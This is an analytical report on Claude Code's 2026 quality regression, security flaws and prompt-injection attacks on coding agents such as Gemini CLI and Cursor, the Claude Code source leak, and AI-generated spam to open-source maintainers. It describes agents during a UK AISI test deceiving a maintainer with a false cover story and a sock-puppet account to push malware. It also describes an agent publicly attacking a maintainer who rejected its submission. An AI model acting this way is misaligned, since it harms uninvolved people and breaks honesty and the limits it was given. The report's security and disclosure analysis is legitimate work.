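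Anthropic's postmortem confirms part of Laurenzo's account. The lower default effort took effect on 4 March, and reads per edit fell from 3.2 in the last week of February to 1.7 in mid-March. In Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that effort affects not only thinking time but also how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking with the user. A model on lower effort should therefore read less before editing and ask more often whether to continue, and Vanik recorded both symptoms.

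The other two changes in the postmortem explain very little of what the logs show. The reasoning bug could have affected only the last week of the logs, and the word limit came two weeks after they ended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the logs begin almost five weeks before the first of those causes.

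None of the three can explain the February decline. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 to 2.8 between the weeks of 2 and 16 February, about three-quarters of the total drop to 1.6. The introduction of adaptive thinking fits the timing, and Cherny had found that it could fail, but the postmortem does not mention it. Anthropic may have investigated further and ruled it out. *Thinking Depth Regression* suggests that the reasoning bug might have caused the empty turns, since a model that keeps losing its reasoning could look from outside like one that never reasoned. That could apply to sessions in April, but not to any from February. The team's much heavier use of Claude is another possible cause of the February decline, and the published figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of adaptive thinking.

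A second group of users had the same difficulty with usage limits. Sean Swanson, a Claude Code user, analysed 119,866 requests to find out why people were reaching their limits so quickly. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid reprocessing a long conversation for every message. Until 5 March, all the cached text in Swanson's data was kept for an hour, but from 8 March most of it expired after five minutes. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, confirmed that the change was deliberate and argued that it saved money overall. After the postmortem came out, *Thinking Depth Regression* withdrew the cache explanation in favour of the reasoning bug, which also drained usage limits. That correction may go too far, because the shorter cache lifetime began nearly three weeks before the bug and both could have used up customers' allowances.

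Users had correctly noticed that Claude Code had become worse, although Cherny was probably right that hiding the reasoning had done no harm. A company still has to explain the problems its customers observe, even when they are wrong about the cause.

### How the reasoning bug escaped review

Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, including the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can see why it made each edit. If a user leaves a session for more than an hour, the conversation drops out of the cache, and the next message is slow and expensive because the servers have to process everything again. Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, in which one message after a break could use up a noticeable part of a customer's allowance.

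Anthropic's engineers meant to shorten the conversation once, when the user came back, by deleting old reasoning, and then to keep all new reasoning as usual. Instead, the instruction to delete stayed on until the user restarted the program, so at every later turn Claude Code had the servers discard all but the latest block of reasoning. A message sent while Claude was using a tool counted as a new turn, so even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation so that it no longer matched the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

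The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests are likely to include. Even a test that waited an hour could have missed it by stopping after one reply, because the first deletion was intentional. The bug also involved the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who saw the code for only one of them would have had trouble recognising it. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

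An experiment on the company's internal servers also made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the version customers had.

Anthropic called an idle session a "corner case". Willison (2026) disagreed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as the postmortem. He had 11 such sessions open at the time, had already closed dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. One programmer's habits can't show how common this is, and the postmortem does not give the share of users affected by any of the three changes it describes. But users who returned to old sessions all day were testing that condition without having to come up with the test.

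### Two readings of Anthropic's conduct

Many users thought Anthropic had dismissed them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Several users said online that they had been "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but called the month's wait for it "crummy".

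Anthropic says its engineers began investigating reports in early March but could not distinguish them from normal variation, and that neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the faults. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. The company told Nolan that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full.

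The record partly supports both sides. Cherny closed Laurenzo's issue while a serious bug remained in the product, and his "Confirmed" was mistaken. Anthropic had also given the same explanation about normal variation in September 2025, and it is less persuasive the second time. But the company had announced the lower effort setting, restored the old one five days after Laurenzo filed her issue, and disclosed the harm from the word limit, which outsiders had not identified. It also thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and credited them with making the repairs possible.

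Anthropic states in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true of the spring changes only in the narrow sense that the company did not alter the models. On 4 March it knowingly accepted slightly worse results in return for speed. Most customers don't choose between a model and a harness, and Claude Code gave them worse results by Anthropic's own measurements.

Some users suspected that the real purpose of the changes was to save scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but this doesn't prove that saving computing power was the main reason. Shorter reasoning and shorter conversations make the service both faster for customers and cheaper for the company to run, so the changes would have looked the same whichever aim mattered more.

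Critics' own measurements add little evidence. Kennedy said his team had recorded a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks, but that is again one team's experience. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, a software security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These results show almost no change over time, though OpenAI's models did better, introducing vulnerabilities in about 30% of tasks.

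### Whether Anthropic kept its promises

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports without invading their privacy. During the spring faults, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users described, this time because they were too narrow to catch faults in the harness. These faults do not show that Anthropic broke its promises, which mainly concerned the servers.

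Anthropic gave a longer list of planned changes in its April 2026 postmortem. More of its staff would use the exact version that customers have. The company would run a broad set of evaluations on each model separately for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would go through a trial period and then a gradual release. Anthropic would also improve its automated code reviewer and give it access to more of the surrounding code. It would explain product decisions through a new account on X and in threads on GitHub.

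A Reddit user soon reported that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had supposedly removed them. InfoQ took this as confirmation that the reversal was incomplete. However, the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits Anthropic said it had withdrawn. The company may have removed those limits and left other instructions in place.

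The higher effort setting seems to have lasted. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists high as the default for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that AMD would embed Claude across its software development and engineering teams. The plan was part of a wider partnership between AMD and Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that Laurenzo's problems had gone away.

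*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other promises, and it comes from Anthropic itself. It describes the release process as of October. New features go to employees first, then to customers who have chosen the latest version, and finally to those on the stable one. Engineers can switch many features off quickly if something goes wrong. This is consistent with the promise of gradual release. The promise about staff is more doubtful, because employees who try features early are using a different product from the customers', and such differences helped to hide the reasoning bug. Some employees may also use the public version, but the description does not show how many. Outsiders also have no easy way to check whether Anthropic evaluates every change to the prompt.

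Between June and September, the number of changes the Claude Code team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%. That is encouraging, but the comparison starts after the spring faults, so it can't show whether the team does better than it did before them. It also counts only faults that somebody noticed, and the team took 15 days to notice and repair the reasoning bug.

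Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and software does most of the reviewing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that no one keeps a complete mental picture of the code, and describes one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. More rounds will catch more ordinary mistakes, but a fault that spans several systems and appears only after a user has been away for an hour is harder to catch. Anthropic is relying on its automated reviewers to detect connections that its engineers no longer try to remember.

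## Uninvited scrutiny of coding agents and how vendors answered

Claude Code users complained publicly when its answers got worse. A security researcher who finds that an attacker could use an agent to steal data or take over a computer, however, normally tells the maker privately first. They then have to agree on how serious the flaw is, who should fix it and when to make it public.

### Two flaws in Gemini CLI

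Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later Tracebit, which sells security tools, reported that an attacker could hide instructions in a project's files and make the agent send a developer's credentials to the attacker's server. The developer only had to ask about the project and approve one harmless-looking command. The attack combined prompt injection with two faults in the harness: a weak check on which commands the user had approved, and a display that could hide part of what the agent ran.

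Google first gave the report a priority of 2 and a severity of 4, on scales where lower numbers are more urgent. It changed both to 1 on 23 July and released a fix two days later. The report therefore had the low rating for 26 of the 28 days that users waited. This suggests that the delay came more from a mistake in triage than from a difficult repair, although engineers may have started work before the rating changed.

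Google responded to a draft of Tracebit's account by pointing to sandboxing, which isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer. It added that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. But SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* points out that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. Users also could not learn from the warning that approving one command might let a different one through.

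Several other people independently found at least the weak approval check before the fix came out, so an attacker could have found it too. It would be hard to tell whether one did. Gemini CLI's logs seemed to keep what users had typed but not the commands the agent had run, so worried users might have had to search their old projects for planted text.

In April 2026 Pillar Security, another security company, reported a flaw in how Google used Gemini CLI to run its own projects. Google had set up an agent to read and label new issues in several public repositories, where anyone with a GitHub account could write one. The agent approved all its own actions. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that instructions hidden in an issue could make the agent reveal credentials. An attacker could then have changed Gemini CLI's code and reached everyone who installed the next version.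 Google had tried to keep one important credential away from the agent, but the agent could still access a copy.

| | Tracebit's report | Pillar's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who was at risk | Developers who used the agent on a stranger's code | Potentially everyone who installed Gemini CLI |
| First report | 27 June 2025 | 16 April 2026 |
| First protective step | The fix itself | Google switched off the faulty setup in several repositories after one day |
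| Fix | After 28 days | After 8 days |
| Researchers' full account | After 31 days | After 19 days |

According to Pillar's summary, the patch took two days, but its timeline shows eight days from the first report, or four from the day Pillar demonstrated the full attack. Pillar also found the same vulnerable setup in at least eight Google repositories besides Gemini CLI, and traced its wider use to example files that Google had published for other developers to copy.

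GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists Google's advisory with the maximum severity score of 10. The advisory also covers a separate finding by Novee Security about how Gemini CLI decides which folders to trust, so the 10 is not a score for Pillar's whole attack. Lisichkin attributes the score to one fault, which made the agent ignore its operator's list of permitted tools when it approved its own actions. The new version follows that list. The update also changed the rules for trusting folders, which could break some customers' existing automated setups.

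For one half of its attack, Pillar made an agent leak real credentials in Draco, a live Google repository. For the other half, the takeover of Gemini CLI, it copied Google's setup into its own account and relaxed the system prompt. The second test showed what a hijacked agent could have done, but not how often a planted issue would have hijacked the real one. Pillar considers system prompts an unreliable defence anyway, and attackers in Gray Swan's competitions hijacked every model at least once, which supports that view.

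In August, *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) described another vulnerability, which could let an attacker reach a Google Cloud project through an issue on Gemini CLI's tracker.

### A flaw or the user's responsibility

Google eventually took responsibility for the problems in both reports. The security company LayerX reported that any extension a user adds to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can read the user's API keys and session tokens because the editor does not keep them in protected storage. Cursor acknowledged the issue but, unlike Google, replied that users are responsible for deciding what they trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that the issue was still unresolved on 28 April and that LayerX itself assigned the severity score of 8.2.

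Cursor's position has some merit, since nobody has to install an extension, and a malicious one can do harm in many ways. But however carefully users choose extensions, they cannot keep their keys from the ones they install, and only Cursor can change how the editor stores those keys. The score of 8.2 is reasonable if users may expect an extension that changes the editor's colours to have no access to their keys, but much too high if installing a bad extension is simply the user's mistake.

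The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, lists several Cursor flaws and notes that some remained unresolved in April. It does not settle the dispute, and its summary is labelled "AI generated" and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

Novee found a second Cursor flaw, which let a malicious repository make the editor run an attacker's code. The flaw received a CVE number and a score of 8.1. CSO Online's *Critical Cursor bug could turn routine Git into RCE* (2026) quotes an explanation that the cause lay in Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and not in Cursor's core logic. One of Git's features became dangerous once an agent started using Git by itself. On that account, neither product was faulty alone, but Cursor's makers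 chose to combine them and were best placed to check the result.

Press reports also differ on how much the victim had to do, which affects how many people were at risk. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*, the attack succeeds when a developer merely copies the repository, but CSO Online reports that the developer must also work with it afterwards.

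### "Friendly Fire"

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, published an attack on Claude Code and Codex called "Friendly Fire". Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added files to a copy of a popular open-source library and asked each agent to test the library's security. The added documentation made a harmful program look like part of the job, and the agents ran it without asking the user. Milanov and Khlaaf had written the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same files also worked against GPT-5.5 and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The two newer Claude models sometimes noticed something odd about the added files but ran the program anyway.

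The attack needs a mode in which software approves commands that seem safe, instead of leaving approval to the user. The Hacker News (2026) points out that users have to switch this mode on and that nobody has reported a real attack of this kind. The demonstration stopped once the program had run, so it did not show how much further an intruder could get. Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they do not say how many times they tried, so their result cannot be compared with Gray Swan's success rates.

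The AI Now Institute concludes that better models cannot fix the weakness, because a language model does not reliably separate the material it reads from the instructions it should follow. It advises organisations not to give outside material to any agent that can run commands. This would rule out using such agents to review other people's code, which both companies promote them for. The institute also doubts that human approval is an adequate safeguard, because people who must approve every step become tired and stop checking.

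Four models from two companies are a narrow basis for a claim about all future models. Gray Swan's later tests of Claude Fable 5.1 support the weaker claim that vendors can make attacks much less likely to succeed, but that an attacker who can keep trying should expect to succeed eventually. Anthropic's protection sharply reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in most of the coding scenarios.

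The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI of the finding, although neither company's disclosure policy covered it. The Hacker News report includes no reply from either company, but the documentation that the AI Now Institute cites gives some idea of their positions. OpenAI recommends running Codex in a sandbox, and Anthropic offers its automatic mode as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks. Milanov and Khlaaf answer that other researchers have found ways out of Claude Code's sandbox, though the pair did not attempt this in their own test. A sandbox would still have made it harder for their attack to cause serious damage.

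Anthropic had responded very differently to an earlier report with similar consequences. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, found that a project's configuration files could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands and leak credentials. Anthropic worked closely with them and fixed every reported flaw before they published in February. A configuration file acts directly on the harness, so engineers can add a check that blocks the attack. The documentation in "Friendly Fire" had to influence the model's decisions, and no line of code was wrong. This difference helps explain why a company might treat the configuration flaws as vulnerabilities and the "Friendly Fire" attack as a known limitation, but the distinction doesn't protect a user whose computer runs the harmful program.

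OpenClaw's maintainers made a similar distinction when they declined to count it as a bug that people who share an agent also share its access. In each of these disputes, the vendor judged the report against the product's intended design, while the researcher relied on what a user might reasonably expect. A severity score can't settle such a dispute because someone must first decide what counts as a failure.

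### What one month of disclosures showed about vendors

In August 2025, independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series on flaws in more than a dozen AI agent products, including Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. He wrote in the series announcement, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities and that he had reported them all to the vendors. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering.

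Rehberger wanted publication to put pressure on slow vendors. The project's website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), lists holding unresponsive vendors accountable and shortening repair times among the project's aims. He did not summarise the response times in figures, so the announcement can't be used to calculate an average or rank the companies.

Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 reports and found that an "alarming number" of the flaws were still unfixed after the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger gave vendors. It seemed to him that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. For example, cutting off an agent's internet access keeps it from leaking data online, but also from installing the software a project needs. If Willison is right, the delays came less from slow triage than from vendors' reluctance to give up features.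 Rehberger was harsher in the abstract of a conference talk, arguing that the industry was getting used to insecure designs while shifting responsibility to users.

The series also shows that one failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is secure. In July 2025, Tracebit tried its Gemini CLI attack on Codex and Claude Code, and neither appeared vulnerable. Within weeks, Rehberger published other ways to make both leak data or act for an attacker.

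### What followed the exposure of Claude Code's source

The accidental release of Claude Code's source on 31 March 2026 let outsiders examine the code of a closed product. Anthropic confirmed the exposure in a statement to Axios, calling it "human error, not a security breach" and saying that it involved no customer data or credentials (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The release did not include the Claude models. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) adds that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

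Developers found dozens of finished but unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. They also found two practices that would have been hard to establish from outside. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the program searched users' messages for swearing and phrases such as "this sucks", and apparently logged that the user was unhappy. Other code removed Anthropic's names, even "Claude Code", from the agent's contributions to public projects, so that the work looked entirely human.

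Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, was relaxed about the first practice. He took it as a way to measure whether users were becoming more frustrated from one release to the next, which could have helped Anthropic during its spring quality problems. He objected more strongly to the second, saying that hiding internal code names is reasonable but having an AI pretend to be a person is "a different thing". Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

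Access to the source also led Adversa AI, a security company, to discover a flaw in how Claude Code handles the list of commands that users have told it never to run. The program stopped enforcing this list when a command was unusually complex. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) explains that Anthropic had introduced this shortcut to stop the program from freezing, assuming that no legitimate user would need such a long command. In these cases, Claude Code asked for permission instead of refusing, without telling the user that the ban no longer applied. In automated setups, where nobody is present to answer, it ran the command.

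*Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that the researchers found the flaw by reading the leaked code. That fits Anderson's argument that access to source code makes flaws easier for both defenders and attackers to find. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic has since dealt with the flaw.

Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* mentions a popular Reddit post by a user who said they had used the leaked code, with Codex's help, to find and fix the cause of Claude Code's excessive token use. Kilo competes with Anthropic, and the post is only one person's claim. The user may have found a bug that Anthropic later blamed for draining usage limits, which was in the product until 10 April, but nobody has shown that it was the same fault.

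Anthropic used copyright law to remove the copies. GitHub can disable every copy linked to a repository if there are more than 100 and the complainant states that most of them infringe. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub shut down a network of over 8,100 repositories on that basis. Anthropic soon narrowed its claim to just under a hundred repositories, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, so nearly 99% of the blocked repositories fell outside the narrowed claim.

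The design remained public after the takedowns. The student Sigrid Jin and a collaborator quickly produced Claw-Code, a rewrite in another programming language that its creators say contains none of Anthropic's files. Heise notes that Anthropic also faces a copyright difficulty, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of the original code and American courts do not grant copyright to works created entirely by AI.

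The leak harmed some people who had no part in Anthropic's mistake. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes a GitHub repository that offered an "unlocked" version of the leaked program but installed information-stealing malware. The repository appeared near the top of Google's results for a time. Trend Micro dates the first such lures to within 48 hours of the leak, but lists them as part of a campaign that had been using fake AI tools since February. The criminals would probably have deceived some developers anyway, but the leak gave them more attractive bait.

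### Who bears the risks

Users bear the risk of an attack until a fix arrives, and they usually know the least about it. Coordinated disclosure deliberately keeps them uninformed in the hope that attackers stay uninformed too. This is reasonable for a few weeks while the vendor works on a repair. It serves users poorly if the vendor has given the report a low rating or decided that nothing needs fixing, because they lose a chance to protect themselves and get nothing in return.

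Publishing an attack that has no fix also creates risk. The AI Now Institute removed the harmful part of its program before posting the files, but it also published a detailed explanation of the attack because it believed organisations needed to change how they used the agents immediately. Attentive security teams can do that, but hobbyists who never read security news remain just as exposed, to attackers who now know more. Even after a fix is released, attackers can study it and target people who have not updated.

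For companies, the main risks are lost secrets, repair costs and damage to their reputation. Competitors could read Anthropic's plans for unreleased features, and takedowns could not undo that. Public scrutiny can also produce unfair accusations. Nolan quotes Roy Paz, a LayerX researcher, who thought someone at Anthropic had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied it, and Fortune updated the article. Outsiders could see that the file should not have been in the package, but not how it got there. Similarly, Claude Code's users could see that quality had declined without knowing why.

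Researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, particularly if they test on a company's live systems. Pillar's test on Draco briefly put Google's credentials on a public page. The researchers immediately blanked the page and told Google, which Pillar says cooperated well, but a less friendly company could have treated the test as an intrusion. Axios mentions that Anthropic had earlier sent a takedown notice after outside developers reverse-engineered Claude Code. During the UK AI Security Institute's invited tests, OpenAI had to stop its enforcement system from banning the testers. Uninvited researchers have no such protection unless the company offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules.

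Developers who only shared or copied code can also be harmed. The owners of the roughly 8,000 repositories that Anthropic dropped from its claim had lost access to their work because a rule treats all copies in a network alike.

### Which cases reach the public

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. Tracebit recommends its own decoy credentials in the same article that describes the Gemini CLI flaw. Pillar announced a product for securing automated coding agents on 3 May 2026, published its account of Google's flaw two days later, and ended that account by inviting readers to buy the product. The findings can still be true, and Google's fixes are good evidence that both Gemini CLI flaws were real. The commercial interest matters more in a case like LayerX's, where LayerX set the severity score itself and the vendor disputed whether it had anything to fix.

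Rehberger worked on his series in the evenings and at weekends, and the AI Now Institute does not sell security software. But the institute was arguing against the US government's rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence, and an attack that no vendor could fix suited that argument.

Some headlines exaggerated the severity of these flaws. SecurityWeek called the flaw in Claude Code's list of forbidden commands "critical", although Adversa had rated it "high", one level lower. CSO Online also used "critical" for the Cursor flaw that scored 8.1, although that rating normally starts at 9.

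Dramatic flaws are also more likely to become articles. A researcher who reports a minor flaw and gets a polite reply and a quick fix has little to write about, and one who finds nothing has even less. Tracebit's unsuccessful attempts on Codex and Claude Code take up a few lines near the end of its article. Someone who has received a legal threat may publish nothing. The published cases therefore can't show how often outsiders find serious flaws or how long vendors usually take to respond. Google took 28 days in 2025 and eight days in 2026, perhaps because it had become faster at handling reports, or perhaps only because the later report came with Google's own credentials on a public page.

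## How open contribution and reporting channels are abused

Tracebit and Pillar reported the flaws they found to Google in good faith. Other people use open channels to try to plant harmful code or to send reports they have not checked. By 2026, some of the senders were AI agents.

### Destructive code in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code, and its source code is public. In July 2025 an outsider got commands into version 1.84.0 that were intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the commands arrived in a pull request.

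According to the *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the system that builds the extension's releases held a GitHub credential with broader rights than it should have had. The intruder used the credential to add code to the repository, and a release then included that code automatically. A maintainer is supposed to approve outside code before it enters the product, but anyone with this credential could skip that step.

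The malicious code reached customers' computers and failed to run only because it contained a syntax error. AWS replaced the credential, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also told people to update any copies they had derived from the extension, which withdrawing the official version would not fix.

Outside security researchers helped catch the outsider's change by alerting AWS. In the first version of its public notice, on 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that the issue had not affected users. Two days later it acknowledged that it had distributed the code. Both versions are consistent with nobody having lost data, but a customer who read only the first could have concluded that the change never left the repository.

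A product's system prompt can be another target, because a few sentences of ordinary English may be enough to change how the product behaves. On 14 May 2025 somebody altered the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, without authorisation. Grok began to lecture users about "white genocide" in South Africa, once in reply to a question about a picture of a dog (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). xAI then published Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised, in a statement quoted by the South African site IT-Online, that the public could review every change and comment on it. Outside readers can check the published text, but the prompt is only one of the controls on a chatbot's answers. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about the others.

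### A Claude model's attack on a volunteer project

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real software projects during a government test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well agents could break into computer systems by asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models.

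Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious attack was on myNetwork, a public project unrelated to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had wrongly connected the project's developer with the simulated target. The agent sent the developer a pull request containing code that would install malware.

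Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent then changed the code, claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing, and pressed the maintainer to accept the rest. It also used a second account to pose as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and liked it. Demir did not know he was arguing with software, and with two accounts against him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code on an isolated system, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

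Demir also found an issue on another of the developer's projects that contained hidden instructions for the developer's own copy of Claude Code. A maintainer who uses an agent to read incoming issues may therefore expose the agent to an attack that no person reading the page would see.

AISI discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour, three days after the first unauthorised actions. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Demir and the maintainer were among those people, and neither had agreed to take part in a test.

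The figures cannot be used to estimate how often Claude attacks open-source projects. AISI traced most of the 19 unauthorised actions to one long effort by a single agent, and the nine runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too. AISI could not establish when the agent had recognised that it was dealing with real people.

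Anthropic accepted part of the blame in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, which attributed this case and three earlier ones to poor operational security and two faults in the company's models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that let it keep believing its surroundings are simulated. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must now cut off internet access by default, state the limits of the exercise in every prompt, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works.

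myNetwork had one advantage over Amazon in that its attacker needed a person's consent, and the attempt to get it left a public argument that strangers could read and join.

### Floods of reports

Most unwanted submissions are not attacks. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), people have an incentive to send them because they may get credit or a CVE in their name, while the maintainer has to deal with the submission.

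In early 2026, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, estimated for Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now getting hundreds at a time, he said, and a report could take two to eight hours to check. At those rates, a popular project used to spend 4 to 24 hours a week checking reports. A batch of 200 would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work for one person.

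These figures are one expert's estimates of conditions at some projects, but they fit what maintainers described. OpenClaw had made the problem worse by letting almost anyone set up an agent to search projects for flaws and submit reports unattended. Robinson added that many senders could not answer follow-up questions about what they had supposedly found. A maintainer can ask for details missing from a vague report, but that doesn't work if the sender never understood the report.

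Rejecting a submission can also cause trouble for maintainers. Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a submission from an AI agent because the project did not accept submissions from agents. The agent reportedly published a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", and apologised the next day.

The best-known casualty of the flood was the bug bounty for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, which is at least 20 reports for each real flaw, or 40 to 160 hours of checking if Robinson's range applies to all of them. Stenberg could probably dismiss many faster, but he wrote that some took a long time to disprove and that the work took "a serious mental toll".

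Stenberg ended curl's bounty and, after a month's break, began accepting security reports again without paying for them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) corrected its account of where to send them, because curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub and then back.

Whether curl benefits from ending payment depends on who stops reporting. Suppose again, with invented figures, that 100 reports contain five real flaws and each report takes four hours to review, or 80 hours per flaw. If ending payment removes 70 bad reports and one good one, the remaining 29 take 116 hours and contain four flaws, or 29 hours per flaw. The maintainer saves 284 hours but misses one flaw, which is worthwhile if the flaw is minor but disastrous if it lets attackers take over users' computers. Maillart and colleagues found that bounty hunters move to programmes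 with better odds, which suggests that curl will lose some skilled reporters as well as careless ones.

### When the reports got better

Robinson also co-wrote a more hopeful guide, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), which OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation published in May. It describes the first AI-written reports as mostly junk but says that quality improved markedly a few months into the year. The guide relies on the experience of maintainers and security engineers and gives no measured rate of valid reports. The claim is plausible because the tools had improved. Axios had already reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries, and that AISLE's agent had found three in OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption.

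Better reports may not reduce maintainers' work. A maintainer can reject an obviously false report in minutes but has to investigate a convincing one, and then repair the flaw if it is real. Many people also run the same tools on the same code. Aniszczyk and colleagues remark that open source now truly has the many eyes of Linus's law, but that a dozen people may report the same problem at about the same time. Raymond's argument for a large crowd relied on its members looking in different places. If they all use the same model, later testers add duplicates that someone has to recognise and close.

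The guide warns that AI tools also tend to exaggerate severity because they do not know how people have set up the software or what else is on the system. OpenClaw's maintainers rejected most reports that claimed critical severity. The project does not show how many of those came from AI, but a maintainer who reviews reports in order of claimed severity may be starting with the least reliable ones.

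GitHub and its owner Microsoft ran a pilot to check AI bug findings before maintainers saw them. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports and sent these privately to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, they sent on fewer than one finding in 20. That is close to curl's rate of valid reports, but the comparison is loose because the pilot may have dropped duplicates and trivial faults as well as false alarms.

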